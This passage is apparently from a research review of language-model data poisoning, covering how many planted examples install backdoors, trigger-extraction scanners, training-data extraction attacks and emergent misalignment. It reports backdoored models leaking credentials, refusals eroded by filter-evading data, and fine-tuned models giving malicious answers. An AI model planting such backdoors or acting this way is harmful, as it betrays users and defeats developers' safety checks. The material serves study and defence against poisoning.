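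The measure of success was how much the perplexity of the models' output rose after the trigger. A rise of more than 50 indicated clear gibberish. With 250 planted documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

Model size and dataset size grew together in this design, so larger models' ability to learn from fewer examples might have offset the effect of dilution. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues kept model size fixed by using three checkpoints of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean pretraining. They trained each checkpoint on batches made up entirely of poisoned examples, which taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. All three reached high attack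 success after four batches, although the last had trained on about four times as much clean text as the first.

The Pythia experiments also hint at why the count matters. When the researchers packed more poisoned examples into each poisoned batch, they needed more poisoned examples in total. They guess that the model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data, and that dense packing uses up the examples in fewer steps, but they leave this for further study. With 1,024 examples per batch, for instance, 2,560 poisoned ones fill half of each of 5 batches or a tenth of each of 25. If they are right, a few examples that a stranger scatters through a large dataset are already spread out efficiently, since almost every one gets its own step.

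### How clean training wears a backdoor down

A long stretch of clean training after poisoning can greatly weaken the attack, even if clean training between poisoned steps does little to weaken it. In the Llama experiments, Souly and colleagues compared poisoned examples shuffled throughout fine-tuning with ones concentrated at the beginning or the end, and found that shuffling worked best. Poisoning at the beginning was mostly ineffective by the time training finished, and after 100,000 further clean examples attack success had fallen to nearly zero, however many poisoned examples the model had trained on.

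Poisoned examples placed at the end of training worked well when there were at least 100 of them and the learning rate stayed constant. They failed when the learning rate fell steadily, because the last steps were too small. Oddly, 20 poisoned examples had some effect at the beginning of training but none at the end. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning on harmless data first makes the backdoor harder to learn. In support of this, late poisoning took fewer examples after a short clean phase than after one ten times as long. The amount of clean data therefore matters when it all comes first, but it hardly matters when the data is shuffled, as it usually is.

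Pretraining on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor in Pythia. The rate depended on how the poison had been mixed into the training data, even among models that had all started with attack success near 100%. Near-trigger accuracy, which the poisoning had lowered, recovered much faster than attack success fell, so for a while clean training made the backdoor more precise and harder to discover by accident.

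Training directly against the planted behaviour weakens it faster. Souly and colleagues took two GPT-3.5-Turbo models with the German backdoor and fine-tuned them on German questions answered in English. About 100 such examples cut attack success to below 30%, but a real defender would rarely know which behaviour to train against.

Other results conflict on whether backdoors survive further training. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that clean fine-tuning reduced the success of simple backdoors to 0% in one small model and below 5% in another, although backdoors with optimised triggers survived. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) poisoned the written reasoning that a model learns from, and further clean fine-tuning only reduced the attack's success from 81% to 80%. A developer can't count on later training to remove a backdoor unless that training resembles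 what the attacker planted.

### Backdoors built from a single word of agreement

In the Llama experiment, the poisoned examples contained complete answers to dangerous questions, which a content filter might catch. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) instead paired a dangerous question and a one-word trigger with only "Sure". As before, an equal number of dangerous questions without the trigger were paired with refusals, and harmless instructions filled the rest of the dataset. They planted between 5 and 250 poisoned examples in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and fine-tuned Llama models with one and eight billion parameters for one epoch.

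The share of triggered questions to which the models replied "Sure" rose to nearly 100% between 20 and 50 poisoned examples. Beyond about 50, the models usually went on to answer the question as well. In the one-billion-parameter model, the share of unsafe answers levelled off at around 80% with the trigger and stayed below 15% without it. The threshold didn't change much with the size of the dataset or the model. The poisoned examples contained no dangerous answers for the models to copy, so the models must have drawn on what they had already learned. Tan and colleagues describe the effect as a gate: once a model has written "Sure", it is more likely to comply than to refuse.

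GPT-3.5-Turbo learned to reply "Sure" from a similar number of poisoned examples. It gave that reply to almost every triggered question but added nothing after it, and it produced practically no unsafe answers even with 400 poisoned examples. Two models can therefore need about the same number of examples to learn a planted response, yet differ greatly in how often they go on to give unsafe answers. Tan and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-3.5-Turbo's more extensive safety training, though they had no access to that training and compared the model only with Llama models.

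Another version of the experiment used no dangerous questions in the fine-tuning data, only harmless ones with the trigger and "Sure". It took about 150 poisoned examples for the model to reply "Sure" reliably. The one-billion-parameter model then gave unsafe answers to roughly 20% of dangerous questions with the trigger, compared with 5% of those without it. A dataset that looks entirely harmless can therefore weaken a model's refusals slightly, but this takes three times as many poisoned examples.

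### Harder behaviours need more examples

Several teams have since found that small numbers of poisoned examples are enough to produce other simple behaviours. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), where the trigger was the length of the input, 90 poisoned examples gave an average success rate of 91%. *PoisonForge* (2026) reports an average success rate of 39% across twelve models with 10 poisoned examples, which made up 1% of the training set. It found no consistent relationship between success rate and model size from 2 to 32 billion parameters.

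A more complicated behaviour required more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model to carry out software tasks by issuing commands. Once the system date reached a chosen year, the backdoor added an unrequested command that leaked the user's credentials. Across 161 training runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately, and counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when these made up almost half of the data. Success became common at about 1,000.

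Near the threshold, success depended heavily on the random seed, with four runs that differed only in seed ending with almost identical training losses but success rates from 23% to 99.7%. Like Souly and colleagues, Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the number of planted examples matters, not their share of the training data. But they varied the amount of clean data only fourfold, so their test of dilution is much weaker than the Llama experiment, which covered a hundredfold range.

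The figure of 250 documents doesn't carry over to harder behaviours in pretraining either. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on 100 billion tokens of web text containing planted documents, then trained them on clean data to operate a computer through typed commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times Souly and colleagues' number, a rare trigger phrase worked on only 1.4% of test requests, even though one success in 32 attempts counted. With 200 times as much poison, it worked on 20%. Each figure comes from a single run.

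Part of the gap is due to timing, since Souly and colleagues tested for gibberish right after pretraining and Hu and colleagues tested after three further stages of clean training. Those stages did not always weaken the backdoor. When the trigger was a type of file path that could occur in ordinary requests, and poison made up 0.1% of the text, the attack's success rate in the largest model was 92.0% after the first clean stage and 92.7% after the last.

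### When the share matters, and when clean data helps the attacker

The backdoors discussed so far all depend on a trigger that clean examples lack. When an attack has no trigger, adding clean data can weaken it. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used subtly slanted answers to make models generally favour a particular person, country or religion. For this attack, 2,000 poisoned examples in a dataset of 5,000 had about the same effect as 4,000 in 10,000, so the effect depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. This is probably because clean answers to similar questions directly counteract the slant, whereas clean examples rarely counteract a response to a trigger they do not contain. General damage to a model also depends on the poisoned share. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found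 that the loss of quality on clean text follows a power law in that share.

Clean data can even help a triggered backdoor attack. Pallakonda and colleagues found that it keeps the behaviour tied to its trigger. Among models with an installed backdoor, 31 of 36 rarely showed the behaviour on ordinary requests when at least half the training examples were clean, compared with only 7 of 27 when most were poisoned.

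Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found a backdoor that failed without clean data. They instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts containing a particular first name. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the fine-tuned model answered in German to 72% of prompts that contained the name and to none that didn't.

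Their explanation is that in the poisoned lists the name and the task always occur together, so training gives the model no reason to connect German with the name in particular. The ordinary lists contain the task without the name, which separates the two. They express this in a simplified statistical model, in which the strength of the backdoor is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that matches the poison in everything but the trigger. The constants a and c measure how strongly the original model resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the strength is 0.03 for the 5,000 poisoned lists alone and 0.76 when 100,000 matching clean lists are added. As the number of clean examples grows,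 the last term vanishes and the strength approaches 1/(1 + c/n_p), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples.

The formula leaves out the effect of batches, which mattered. With 500 poisoned lists in batches of 128, the best success rates in two runs were 10% and 24% with 25,000 clean lists, but 0% and 2% with 200,000, when only about one batch in four contained any poison. With 1,500 poisoned lists, success held up even with 400,000 clean lists. Souly and colleagues' backdoors worked even when the poison was spread far more thinly, perhaps because their poisoned answers showed the planted behaviour openly, while the number lists carried only a faint trace of it.

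Clarke and colleagues' result means that checking a dataset in parts can miss a backdoor. A developer who fine-tuned a test model on one contributor's 5,000 lists would find nothing wrong with the model, but could then create the backdoor by adding those lists to the rest of the dataset.

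## Can planted examples be read back out of a fine-tuned model?

A developer who downloads a fine-tuned model usually gets the weights without the training data, so they can't search that data for poisoned examples. But *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) found that backdoored language models often write out parts of their poisoned examples, including the trigger, in response to an almost empty prompt. The Microsoft team built a scanner on this finding. *Investigating LLM Memorization* (Acharya, Lin and Jha) had already applied one measure of memorisation to both backdoor detection and the extraction of training data.

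### An almost empty prompt

Chat models process conversations in a fixed template, in which special tokens mark where each message begins and ends. If the prompt consists only of the tokens that come before a user's message, the model writes a user's message itself. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used this to recover fine-tuning data. Developers typically introduce the template only after pretraining, so prompting with these tokens tends to produce text from the later stages of training. Many of the outputs from OLMo 2, an open model whose training data is public, were nearly identical to training examples.

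To find such matches, they used an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. In one case, OLMo 2 reproduced a maths problem and its solution but changed most of the multiple-choice options. The output's embedding similarity to the training example was 0.986, where 1 is the maximum, but a string-matching score based on edit distance was only 0.699. They estimate that string matching would have undercounted the extractable data at least tenfold.

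Bullwinkel and colleagues applied the same method to 12 backdoored copies of Phi-4-mini-instruct, a small open model. The backdoor made the model repeat a hostile sentence whenever a five-token trigger came before the user's request. They used four fine-tuning methods (full fine-tuning, LoRA, and LoRA on weights compressed to 4 or 8 bits) with three random seeds each. They sampled each model with 510 decoding settings, from always taking the most probable token to fairly random sampling, which gave 6,120 outputs. They then matched each output to the training example with the most similar embedding.

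Poisoned examples leaked more often and more precisely than clean ones. Among matches with a similarity above 0.7, the training examples that came up most often all contained the trigger. The outputs also matched a wider variety of poisoned examples than clean ones. The rates differed between models:

| Model | Outputs containing the trigger | Outputs containing the planted answer |
|---|---|---|
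| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.5% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 80.3% | 46.6% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 95.3% | 63.1% |

These rates are less striking given that half of the 2,600 training examples were poisoned, all with the same trigger and the same answer. A model that wrote user messages in the same proportions as its training data would produce the trigger about half the time, even with no special tendency to memorise poisoned text. The rate for Phi-4-mini is close to that, as are the rates for a second backdoor, which inserted security flaws into code (42% in Phi-4-mini and 51% in Llama). Only the higher rates in the table suggest that a model produced poisoned text more often than it appeared in the training data.

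The similarity scores are also hard to interpret. Every poisoned example contains the same sentence repeated many times, so an output that combined the trigger and this sentence with a new question would closely resemble the poisoned examples. The scores are good evidence that the models stored what the poisoned examples had in common, but weaker evidence that they stored any particular example. Barbero and colleagues counted a text as memorised only if its similarity score was above 0.95, but they used a different embedding model, so the two cut-offs aren't directly comparable.

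### From leaked text to a trigger

A developer checking an unfamiliar model doesn't know which of the 510 outputs, if any, contain a trigger. The scanner first removes template text and duplicates, then groups outputs that share distinctive runs of four to six characters. Within each group, it keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. Biologists use a similar technique to find recurring patterns in DNA.

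The scanner takes the strings from the largest group and cuts them into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. It puts each candidate in front of a few prompts and computes a score, which should be low for a real trigger:

score = γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence

The attention term measures how much the prompt's tokens attend to those of a candidate trigger. In the backdoored models, the tokens of a real trigger attended mainly to one another, and the rest of the prompt attended to them very little. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the model processes the trigger almost separately from the request.

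Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. It is about 6.9 if a thousand tokens are equally likely, and zero if one token is certain. A normal request for a poem leaves many possible continuations, but a trigger that always produces the same sentence brings the entropy close to zero. The scanner penalises candidate triggers that only make the model stop or repeat a single token, since these also reduce entropy.

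To compute the divergence term, the scanner records the model's output without the candidate, then computes the average log-probability of those tokens with the candidate present. The more the candidate changes the model's output, the lower this term is.

The scanner runs a final test on the ten candidates with the lowest scores. For the hostile-sentence backdoor, it adds each candidate to the start of 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. If the answers become much more alike, the scanner flags the model. For the insecure-code backdoor, the researchers use a program that finds security flaws, and flag a model if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable code.

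They describe the method as needing no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. This is true of the first two steps, but the final test has to suit the behaviour, and they weighted the three terms differently for the two backdoors. A picture agency worried about wrong names in captions would have to design its own test.

### Detection rates and limits

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) with the hostile-sentence backdoor. Two of the 41 came from a public repository, and the team had poisoned the rest. The scanner also detected five of the six models with the insecure-code backdoor. It didn't always need to recover the whole trigger, because part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. In one of the insecure-code models, it found a string that barely resembled the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

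The scanner missed five models with the hostile-sentence backdoor. In two of them, the trigger was not among the strings that the scanner extracted from the outputs. In the other three, the scanner ranked fragments of the planted answer above the trigger. These fragments also came from the poisoned data, but putting them in front of a question did not activate the backdoor.

The test for fixed answers raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. Even if the true false-alarm rate were 20%, the test would raise none on 13 clean models about one time in eighteen. Anyone scanning a repository with thousands of models would need a much tighter estimate of that rate.

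Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested two earlier scanners on their models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the planted answer instead of the trigger, so it only works on backdoors with a fixed answer. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model imitates them. This requires some idea of the planted behaviour, and the team gave ICLScan the exact hostile sentence.

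| Model | BAIT | ICLScan | Bullwinkel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77% | 42% | 83% |

The new scanner did best on all four, but its lead over BAIT on the last two is small. The comparison may not be exact, because BAIT's percentages are consistent with groups of 7 and 13 models, while those of the other two scanners are consistent with groups of 6 and 12.

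The scanner needs the model's weights, so it can't check a model available only through an online service. It also focuses on fixed triggers, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger. In a blog post about the work, Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that a developer planted as a fingerprint to identify a model. Microsoft also says the team has not explored applying the scanner to multimodal models.

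The small share of poisoned examples in the training data may be a more serious limit. If outputs roughly mirror the training data, a dataset with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000, enough for a working backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments, would put the trigger in only about 5 of 510 outputs. The picture agency's forty false captions among 20,000 would appear in about one. The scanner looks for strings that recur across many outputs, so it could easily miss strings that appear in so few. The loss for a VLM also doesn't cover the picture, so the agency's model might write out a false caption but has not learned to produce the photograph that acts as the trigger.

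### What leakage proves

If a model writes out an arbitrary trigger that was not in its prompt, it must have stored that trigger during training. This does not show that the backdoor depends on the model's ability to recite the trigger. Both abilities come from the same training examples, so they could develop independently. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor still works when the model is prevented from reciting the trigger.

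Their Llama models wrote the planted answer in only 0.5% of the leaked outputs, yet gave it in response to every test prompt that contained the trigger. The answer may have been rare in the leaked outputs because the models often stopped at the end of the user's message. An investigator who searched these outputs for suspicious answers would have found almost nothing, even though the backdoor worked.

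A backdoor can also work when the model leaks hardly anything related to it. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model to reply with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. Users could express this trigger in many ways, and it occurred in about 5% of the training examples. Once the backdoor worked reliably, they sampled 512 outputs from the model without giving it a request. If the outputs had mirrored the training data, about 26 would have expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. Only one had anything to do with Harry Potter, and it was an ordinary question about a book title.

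This result comes from a single model, with outputs only 30 tokens long. The model also differed from Bullwinkel and colleagues' models in trigger type and share of poisoned training data, so we can't tell which difference prevented the leakage. Still, the result means that a developer who finds no planted text in a model's outputs can't conclude that the model is safe.

### Leaking a customer's own data

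The same kind of storage can also let the publisher of a base model recover the private data on which a customer later fine-tunes it, as Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*. Before releasing the model, the publisher trains it to respond to a secret instruction by repeating a user query from its training data that begins with a given word, or by replying that there is no such query. The customer then fine-tunes the model on private data and offers it as an online service. When the publisher sends the secret instruction to this service, the model repeats queries from the customer's data instead of the publisher's.

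Bullwinkel and colleagues could get a model to write a user's message because they chose where the prompt stopped. An online service places whatever the user types inside a complete message, and the model answers as the assistant. The publisher can't control this template, but the secret instruction gets around that by making the model write user queries in its answers.

In tests with 5,000 private training examples, the best attack under practical conditions recovered 76.3% of the queries word for word. The attackers did not know how the queries began, so they tried common opening words from public datasets and sampled 2,000 outputs for each promising word. When they knew all the opening words and how many queries began with each, they recovered up to 94.9% by sampling 200 outputs per query, about a million in total.

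These figures count a query as recovered if it appears anywhere among the outputs, and many outputs are invented. Even for the largest model (32 billion parameters), outputs matched the closest real query by 49% on average when the attackers knew the opening word. The attack recovers only the queries, not the answers, although Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker could have another model answer the queries.

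Tampering made the queries much easier to extract. In one comparison, the instruction extracted 39.6% of them from a tampered seven-billion-parameter model and 9.1% from an ordinary model fine-tuned on the same data. The ordinary model had evidently also memorised some queries during the customer's fine-tuning.

The attack depends on computing the loss on the queries, which a widely used training library does by default. When the researchers left the queries out of the loss, the average match fell from 29.8% to 5.2%. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner may also depend on this, since a trigger is part of the prompt too. The publisher's tampering remained effective with more training on the private data, and the average match rose from 10.5% to 62.9% as the number of epochs increased from one to ten.

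A publisher can also tamper with the code that comes with a model. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used this method to recover, character for character, over 98% of the secrets they targeted, such as access keys.

### Decoys that make a model memorise a secret

An attacker who only contributes training data can also make a model memorise someone else's record. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on secrets in a predictable format, such as a sentence giving a named person's social security number. The attacker knows the rest of the sentence but not the number, and plants decoys that repeat the sentence with random numbers.

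In the most powerful version of the attack, the attacker also controls the training procedure and reverses the sign of the loss on the decoys:

L = Σ L(ordinary examples) − α Σ L(decoys)

Training then makes the real number more probable and the decoys less probable, and α sets how strongly the decoys are suppressed. In a test with GPT-2, the probability of the real number after its sentence was 0.07 without the attack and 0.92 with it.

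Someone who only contributes data can't reverse the sign of the loss, so the attacker puts a short string of tokens in front of each decoy. The attacker optimises this string so that ordinary training on the decoy changes the weights in nearly the same direction as the reversed loss would. This requires a substitute model with the same architecture as the victim's.

Al Mamun and colleagues targeted 100 secrets at once in nine language models and measured the share to which each model gave a probability above 0.50 after training. Without an attack, the share was at most 1%. An attacker who controlled the training procedure raised it to 99% to 100%. An attacker who could only plant data raised it to 54% to 76% in six small models and 98% to 100% in three Llama models. Federated learning did not prevent the attack. One malicious participant out of ten, with control over its own share of the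 training, raised the figure to 83% to 100%.

They also attacked three VLMs, two versions of InstructBLIP and one of LLaVA. The targets were 100 medical forms containing a patient's social security, credit card or phone number. The attacker had each form with the number missing and asked the model to supply it, so the model had to produce it from memory. Without an attack, the models leaked 1% to 7% of the numbers. With planted data alone, the models produced 91% to 98% of the numbers with a probability above 0.10, and 83% to 90% with a probability above 0.50. At a probability of 0.10, ten attempts give a 65% chance of success.

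This is stronger evidence of memorisation than a wrong name in a caption, because no general rule would lead a model to a particular patient's number. But the attack is much more demanding than planting forty captions. It used 100 decoys for each secret, or 10,000 in total, and 20 epochs of training. With 50 decoys for a single secret in GPT-2, the secret's probability reached only 0.09, and using 500 or more also weakened the attack.

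The paper claims that a related technique defeats differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any single example. The noise stopped the models from writing out the secret. The researchers then ranked possible numbers by how sharply the loss rose when they changed a few digits, expecting the steepest rise around the real number. In their test on one secret in GPT-2, the real number came first only when the noise was too weak to give any formal guarantee of privacy. At the strongest setting they tried, it ranked between 51st and 100th.

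## Does the changed behaviour come from memorised examples or from a general rule?

Suppose the picture agency tests its model on photographs of fifty other politicians. If the model names them all correctly, it has memorised a false name for one face. If it misnames many of them, it has learned a more general rule, such as giving politicians wrong names, which no single planted caption contains.

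The same comparison applies to any poisoned model. Perhaps the model stores the planted examples and falls back on them when an input resembles one. Or perhaps training on them changes a general tendency, such as how readily the model refuses. The two hypotheses lead to different expectations:

| Test | If the model relies on stored examples | If the model has learned a general rule |
|---|---|---|
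| New request with the trigger | Effect fades as the request becomes less like the planted ones | Effect holds across requests |
| Altered trigger | Effect fades as the wording moves away from the original | Effect depends on which part of the trigger the rule uses |
| Topic absent from the poisoned data | No effect | Effect appears there too |

Altering the trigger is the least decisive test. A backdoor that works only with the exact trigger could come from memorised examples or from a narrow rule such as "comply after exactly this phrase". Testing on topics absent from the fine-tuning data is the most informative, because the model has no memorised examples of them to reproduce.

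### New requests

A backdoor that works on new requests does more than repeat stored answers. Souly and colleagues kept their test questions separate from the training questions, and used a language model to remove training questions that were too similar to the test questions. So the Llama model that answered 96% of triggered questions can't have copied those answers from the fine-tuning data. At most, it had memorised that it should comply when the trigger appeared.

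The hostile-sentence backdoor requires less generalisation. In the 39 models that Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned with it themselves, the trigger worked on at least 96% of new prompts, but the correct response was always the same sentence. A model could memorise that sentence whole and only had to apply its link to the trigger to new requests.

### Incomplete triggers

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested how much of the trigger this backdoor needs. For every length from zero tokens to the full trigger, they added 100 random selections of the trigger's tokens to new requests and measured how often the model produced the hostile sentence.

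In Gemma 3, the smallest model, a single token from the trigger produced the changed behaviour about half the time. One punctuation mark was enough, and the trigger both opens and closes with it, so a token chosen at random would often be that mark. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini-instruct was less sensitive to fragments. Some models also responded to phrases with a similar meaning to the trigger. The researchers found no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

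If a model responds to fragments of the trigger, it isn't matching only exact copies, but this doesn't show that it learned a broad rule. The trigger's tokens always occurred together in the poisoned examples, so a model could fit those examples equally well by relying on one token or on all of them. This may be why the models differed.

Souly and colleagues' backdoor was much more precise. The Llama model mentioned above had a near-trigger accuracy of 93%, so it rarely complied after a phrase similar to the trigger. The choice of model can't explain the difference, since both teams used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training the models to ignore similar phrases can't explain it either, since neither team did this.

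The proportion of clean data might explain some of the difference. Half of Bullwinkel and colleagues' examples were poisoned, compared with a tenth of those used to train the 93% model. In Souly and colleagues' Pythia experiments, near-trigger accuracy fell when the batches contained only poisoned examples, but stayed high when training also included clean ones.

The tests also differed. Souly and colleagues used a phrase that resembled the trigger, while Bullwinkel and colleagues used real pieces of it. Souly and colleagues' model had also been trained to refuse dangerous questions, and a partly recognised trigger may be too weak to overcome that training. Neither team ran the other's test, so it's unclear how much of the gap between their results comes from the data.

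Bullwinkel and colleagues' second backdoor, which inserted security flaws into code, gives more direct evidence that training data matters. They first followed an existing recipe in which poisoned requests began with one year and clean requests with another. The models learned to respond to both years. When a prompt contained neither, about 41% of Phi-4-mini's programs and 70% of Llama's had security flaws, because the training data had no examples without a year. The team then removed the year from the clean requests. The share of flawed programs on prompts without a trigger fell to about 15% for Phi-4-mini and 10% for two of the three Llama models, though they list the third at 86%.

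### Bad behaviour on unrelated topics

The strongest evidence for a general rule comes from fine-tuning without a trigger. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that this didn't happen when the training data was secure code, or insecure code presented as educational. If memorising insecure code were enough to cause the effect, the educational version should have caused it too.

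Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with bad advice. The OpenAI team generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. They paired the questions with correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on each version. They asked each resulting model 44 questions designed to draw out malicious or unethical answers.

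Training on wrong answers from any of the fields made the model misaligned, whereas training on correct answers did not. For example, after training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked how to make money quickly. Subtly wrong answers had slightly more effect than obviously wrong ones. Safety training made little difference, since a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse became about as misaligned.

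Their reinforcement learning experiment is especially hard to explain by memorisation. The team trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, by having it write its own answers and rewarding the inaccurate ones. The model still became misaligned in many of the fields, even though the training data contained no planted answers for it to memorise.

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into a large number of features, many of which people can interpret. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, and fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens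 the characters who would give such advice, because this lowers the loss. This also strengthens those characters' other habits.

This effect also differs from a backdoor in that it needs more data. In datasets of 6,000 examples, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. That is at least 1,500 bad examples, many times the number Souly and colleagues used to create a working backdoor. With only 5% bad data, the toxic persona feature was already more active, although the model gave no misaligned answers in the test.

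Fine-tuning on about 120 examples of secure code almost completely reversed the misalignment, and correct health advice worked nearly as well. But the model trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Some of the insecure coding could therefore persist after the general misalignment was mostly gone, perhaps because the model had learned the two at least partly separately.

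### How far the behaviour spreads

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) took models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice and tested them on 168 prompts from outside those fields. Between 27% and 35% of their answers were misaligned. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) trained OLMo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters, on wrong advice. More than 95% of its answers were aligned before this training, and more than 40% were misaligned afterwards. The misaligned share was highest for questions about safety and harm, which were closest to the training data, but it was still substantial for questions about the model's views or everyday relationships. Similarity to the training examples therefore still matters, as it would if the model relied partly on stored examples.

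Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured this spread more systematically. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, then tested them on these topics and others, such as cooking and do-it-yourself (DIY). The rates of unsafe answers roughly followed

Φ⁻¹(rate on a new topic) = α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained topic)

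where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope β measures how strongly the two rates rise together. For a given pair of topics, models from different developers lay close to the same line, with some exceptions. When the researchers predicted each model's results from the other models, the predictions explained a median of 67% of the variation in unsafe answers.

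Longer training and changes in the learning rate mostly moved models along the same line relating unsafe medical answers to unsafe answers on other topics. If longer training mainly stored more individual examples, it should have increased unsafe medical answers with little effect on answers about other topics. LoRA and weight decay, which limit how much the weights can change, hardly altered the line's slope.

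The choice of layers had more effect. For models trained on medical advice and tested on DIY, the slope was 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained and 0.37 when only the last three were. If 10% of DIY answers are unsafe when half of the medical answers are, then raising the medical rate to 84% raises the DIY rate to about 26% with the steeper slope and 18% with the shallower one. Excessive flattery, the other behaviour tested, spread almost completely to new topics whichever layers were trained.

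The context in which a model learns a behaviour can also limit how far that behaviour spreads. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers trained a model to cheat at tasks while it played a competitive character. The cheating stayed largely within that role, with a "narrowness" of 34.6 points. When they trained the model to give its usual responses in that role before training it to cheat, narrowness fell to 2.0. A strange trigger phrase might similarly contain a backdoor by marking a context far from the model's normal one, but the experiment did not test triggers.

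In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues created what they call an inductive backdoor, whose trigger and bad behaviour are both absent from the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it took on the murderous goals of the first film's Terminator. The model must have stored the films' plots in pretraining, but the fine-tuning data contained no example of the bad behaviour for it to memorise.

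### Losing refusals through harmless data

Training on harmless answers can also change how a model responds to dangerous requests. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Offset Learning* that this can happen when a model learns to answer harmless questions it would previously have refused. The model may learn to ignore whatever made those particular questions look dangerous, or it may become less likely to refuse in general.

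To separate these possibilities, they inserted alarming keywords into harmless instructions, kept the original harmless answers, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the result. They varied the number of keywords and placed them at the beginning, at the end or in scattered positions. They then gave the model 520 harmful requests and counted every response without a refusal phrase as a successful attack.

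| Keywords added | Refusals of the training instructions before fine-tuning | Attack success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| One, at the beginning | 100% | 13% |
| Four, at the end | 94% | 5% |
| One, scattered | 33% | 11% |
| Four, scattered | 91% | 69% |

Four keywords caused about as many refusals at the end of an instruction as when scattered through it, but the scattered keywords weakened safety far more. The researchers think that when the keywords are always in the same place, the model can learn to ignore whatever appears there, but when they are scattered, it has to become less willing to refuse. A single scattered keyword had little effect because the model seldom refused those instructions in the first place. Each result comes from one training run, but the gap between 5% and 69% is too large to dismiss easily.

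Their main method rewrites whole instructions, without keywords, so that the model is more likely to refuse them. An automated safety filter flagged none of the resulting examples. A judge scored the fine-tuned model's responses to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). The average was 2.82, compared with 1.13 after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions and 4.64 after fine-tuning on openly harmful examples. Two other models showed the same pattern.

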